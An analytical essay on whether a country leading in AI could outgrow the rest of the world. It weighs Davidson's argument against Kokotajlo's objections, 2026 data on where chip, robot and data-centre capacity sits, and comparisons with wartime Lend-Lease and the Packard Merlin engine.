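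The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output after 16.7 years, so it can only describe growth before resources or technology set a limit.

Refusing to trade would also reduce the larger bloc's output. Davidson treats countries that trade freely as one economy. On that basis, the two blocs' combined output would grow from 100 to 200 in five years, and the larger bloc would produce 120 if it kept its 60 per cent share. On its own it would produce 86, which is more than a quarter less. Its share would be only three percentage points higher, though that gain would grow later.

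The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so in this model the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson thinks AGI might first lift the American share above half. He compares this with Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 to 8 per cent, between 1500 and 1900, according to the essay's footnotes. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce 8 parts in 11, or 73 per cent. Britain's rise is weak evidence that a country could go from 25 to 73 per cent in a few years, because it took four centuries and started from a much smaller share. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they would not need such an increase, but they would have to remain allied.

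### Why the factories might be abroad

Davidson also gives a reason to doubt that an American lead in AI would produce an American lead in industry. AI companies would earn the most by combining their systems with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. In his example, German workers follow instructions from American AI to make better robots with existing German machines. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place in other countries, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. The robots in Germany would then build the next generation of robots there, so manufacturing would tend to stay abroad.

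The division of profits would depend on competition. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, but if several companies competed for German customers, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains instead. The American government could ban these sales, but American companies would lose a great deal of revenue, and Chinese companies might take their customers.

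Davidson considers the objection that no country could outgrow the rest of the world because none is self-sufficient. Chipmaking is the hardest case. The most advanced plants need machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and an American firm would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows to replace them. He accepts that ending trade would be costly but thinks a leader might do so anyway. If the United States had over half of world output and a sudden break in trade cut production everywhere to a third of its previous level, it would still have over half. It could then negotiate a better deal from a strong position, or it could instead withdraw from trade gradually. If output doubled every year, a country could recover from such a fall in about 19 months.

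Davidson's reply depends on both sides losing about the same proportion of their output. A country that lost access to chipmaking machines while its rivals kept them would lose far more. The reply also assumes that the leader already produces over half of world output, which would be hard to do if most of the new factories were abroad. His forecast about manufacturing is therefore a problem for his reply, unless the leader counts its allies' factories.

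### Could the host country tax or control them?

Davidson defended his argument in the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. His main critic there was Daniel Kokotajlo, identifiable because he calls *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) his own earlier post. Kokotajlo agreed that AI companies would produce and sell abroad, but did not think this would keep the host countries from falling behind.

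Kokotajlo's main argument was that if AI made the leader's technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, human engineers in Germany would still need months to take a new product apart and copy it, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson answered that the Germans would have AI too, either American or Chinese. Kokotajlo replied that AI six months behind the best might be about a hundred times slower at research, judging by his scenario *AI 2027*, which he called an "extremely unconfident best guess".

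Davidson accepted that such a gap could leave Germany unable to catch up at first. But he expected the rapid improvement in AI software to slow eventually, which would give other countries AI of similar quality. They could then catch up if the industrial explosion still had years to run. Kokotajlo thought the leader would by then have more than half of the world's useful industry.

Davidson argued that output from an American-owned factory in Germany counts as German and that the German government can tax it. Kokotajlo agreed that host countries would receive a substantial part of the profits if the AI leader allowed the tax. But he doubted that the money would buy much, because the leader could keep its best AI and machines for itself. He also pointed out that European colonisers had built factories, mines and railways in Africa, America and India, a comparison Davidson called "chilling".

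Davidson's best example of a partner with bargaining power was ASML. He thought it could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the next AI company to catch up. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson replied that ASML keeps its secrets on offline computers and in its employees' heads, and that replacing its machines would take many months even with its suppliers' help.

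Much of the disagreement depends on whether other countries would get comparable AI in time. Given a six-month lead, Davidson's hosts have a strong position if industry grows slowly, but a very weak one if the number of robots doubles in weeks. Kokotajlo also assumes that nobody attacks the leader or cuts off its trade. That assumption matters a great deal when the factories are abroad, because a host could stop exports at its own ports without going to war.

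### Where the industry is in 2026

The locations of chip plants and data centres below come from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The locations of robot makers come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and the rare-earth figure comes from Just Security. The data centre shares are for 2025.

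| Product or facility | Main locations |
|---|---|
| The most advanced chipmaking machines | Japan, the Netherlands, the United States |
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea, the United States |
| Refined rare earths, for chips and data centres | China, about 90% of capacity |
| Precision gears for robot joints | Japan and, increasingly, China |
| Four-legged robots | Mainly China, where one firm, Unitree, has about 40% of the world market |
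| AI data centres, by computing power | United States about 75%, China 14%, European Union under 5% |

American companies have most of the computing power they need at home, but they rely on other countries for many of the chips in the data centres and for the equipment that makes them.

It is uncertain how far behind China is in chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its production of AI chips at 1 to 2 per cent of the American level in 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, expect China's older chipmaking machines to be able to print millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, in the same year. Both could be right, because the first estimate compares China's output with a much larger American total, while the second describes what China's machines could make.

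China is in a much better position to build robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory takes six to nine months there if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. An existing Western car plant might switch to making robots in six to ten months. The world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. The existing supply of precision gears could support about 500,000 humanoids a year, and Denain and Rivière think production of 5 to 10 million a year would be plausible three years after a sudden jump in demand.

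China also generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if it lost the race to AGI. On these figures, China could start the industrial race with more power and faster construction, though its shortage of chips would limit how many robots it could control.

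### The case for a coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone and should lead a loose network of democracies. They do not propose a formal organisation or a common policy on everything.

Their case rests partly on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay would cost its owner $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. Projects in the United States take about 24 months from approval to first operation, faster than in most countries, but American power supplies are tight and local opposition is growing. Companies could avoid some of the resulting delays by building in several countries. The United States, its major allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

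The allies also have industries the United States could not quickly replace, including Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment and German, Japanese and South Korean manufacturing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* similarly concludes that only a coalition can match China's scale.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that this would give power to host governments, which can tax and inspect data centres and require their owners to work with local firms. They think that even a country with a few per cent of the world's AI computing power could do real harm by threatening to switch it off. Host countries would be vulnerable too, because AI models in a local data centre fall behind without regular updates from the company that made them.

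The partners may want more than a place in an American network. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that they pool their resources and work with the United States where their interests align, but build independent capacity where they need it. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests they could develop advanced models together, and points out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The plan would need far more investment to keep up with the best models, but even a credible attempt could help the partners negotiate better terms.

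The Carnegie proposal is persuasive for data centres because they do not build more data centres. An American company that loses one in a partner country loses its computing power and the money invested in it. If the company lost a robot factory that could build others like it, it would also lose everything that factory might have gone on to build.

### Britain's position or America's

The comparisons with Lend-Lease from here on do not come from these writers on AI.

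An AI leader short of factories would resemble Britain when it asked Packard to build the Merlin engine. It would have a better product and the people who understood it, but would need another country's factories to turn it into large numbers of machines. Working with that partner would teach the partner a great deal.

If an AI leader's partners could not run their factories without its systems, the leader would be in a position like that of the United States under Lend-Lease. It could decide who received its best products and when to stop supplying them. The United States could be both supplier and dependent if its AI ran German factories that made the robots it needed.

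Bargaining power between an AI leader and its industrial partners would depend on which side could manage longer without the other. In the winter of 1940, the United States could manage longer without Britain than Britain could without it. ASML would also be in a strong position if it could wait for a second AI company, but a German manufacturer would be in a weaker one if only one company had AI good enough to keep it in business.

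### How much speed would change

Packard needed 18 to 20 months to produce the Merlin engine in useful numbers. In an economy that doubled every year, total output would roughly triple in that time. An AI leader would therefore have a stronger reason than Britain had to use existing factories, wherever they are, and it would lose more from any dispute that delayed deliveries.

The war is a better guide to the early years of an industrial explosion than to the later ones. Binder expects the first doubling to take several years, because the economy would have to build its robots and machine tools with existing factories. Denain and Rivière use wartime production to estimate how fast this could happen. The growth of American fighter output rose from 1.25 times a year to 2.8 times a year under wartime demand. Synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with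 massive government funding.

In those early years, people would still be negotiating contracts, taxes and export licences at close to their normal pace, so a leader would have time to notice that its partners were gaining too much control and to build more at home. If robots later doubled every few weeks, a partner that delayed exports for three months could finish the talks with several times as many robots as it had when they began.

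### Factories that build factories

Armies used up most Lend-Lease goods by firing, eating or wearing them out. Machine tools were an exception because they went on producing other goods, and a robot factory that could reproduce itself would be a much more extreme exception.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it would be to move production home later. Suppose the AI leader has 25 robots at home and its partners have 75, and every robot builds one more each year. After a year, the leader has 50 and the partners have 150. To have half of all the robots by then, the leader would need to import 50, or two-thirds of those its partners built that year. If it imported none, it would still have only a quarter of all the robots after ten years, though it would have over 25,000 of them.

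Even if the leader owned the robots in partner countries, it might not be able to get them. After Pearl Harbor, a board in Washington assigned American weapons regardless of who had ordered them. Robots would be even harder to share out than weapons, because a robot sent abroad would take its future production with it. The partners would therefore have good reason to keep as many as they could.

Leaving robot factories to partners is therefore probably more dangerous than the wartime history suggests. America's war plants added little to its peacetime growth, but robot factories could add a great deal because they could switch from making weapons to making whatever the economy needed next.

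### Cutting off AI from a distance

Once Packard had the Merlin drawings, Rolls-Royce could not take back the knowledge of how to build the engine. An AI company, however, can cut off a foreign customer at once if the AI runs on the company's own computers. Governments can use this power too. Binder mentions that in 2026 the American government temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release. The ability to cut off access gives an AI leader much more control over its partners than Britain had over Packard.

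An AI leader's control over its partners is closer to the control the United States had over countries that needed its spare parts, but a partner could probably hold out longer. A fighter whose engine has failed cannot fly without a replacement, while AI already running in a local data centre would keep working and only gradually fall behind. The partner could also turn to a competing American company or a Chinese one.

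If an AI leader needed German robots, switching off the German factories would also cut its own supplies. The United States could stop Lend-Lease in August 1945 with little harm to itself because it no longer needed British forces to fight Japan. An AI leader could cut off its partners as safely only once it could replace what they made. Until then, its threat to do so would be most believable in small disputes that a brief interruption could settle.

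### Peace and war

Lend-Lease also depended on a common enemy. An AI leader at peace would have less reason to be generous, and so would its partners.

In peacetime trade, companies that profit from an arrangement have a reason to continue it, and a partner that is paid has less cause for resentment than one that receives aid with conditions. But companies also sell to almost anyone who will pay, which spreads technology. Davidson thinks preventing this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort.

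Nuclear weapons make the comparison with 1940 less exact. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper, wrote to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dominate Russia. Davidson agreed that he had been wrong to leave this out. Another reply in the discussion was that a country with a large enough technological lead might find a way to destroy its opponent's nuclear forces. Until a country can do that, an AI leader with nuclear weapons could fall behind in industry without fearing conquest, although those weapons would do little to make a friendly country deliver robots on time.

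War could also reach the partners' factories first. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Spreading sites across several countries would reduce the risk of losing everything at once, but a partner under attack would want its factories' robots for its own defence and could take them, as the Americans took aircraft from Britain's cash contracts after Pearl Harbor.
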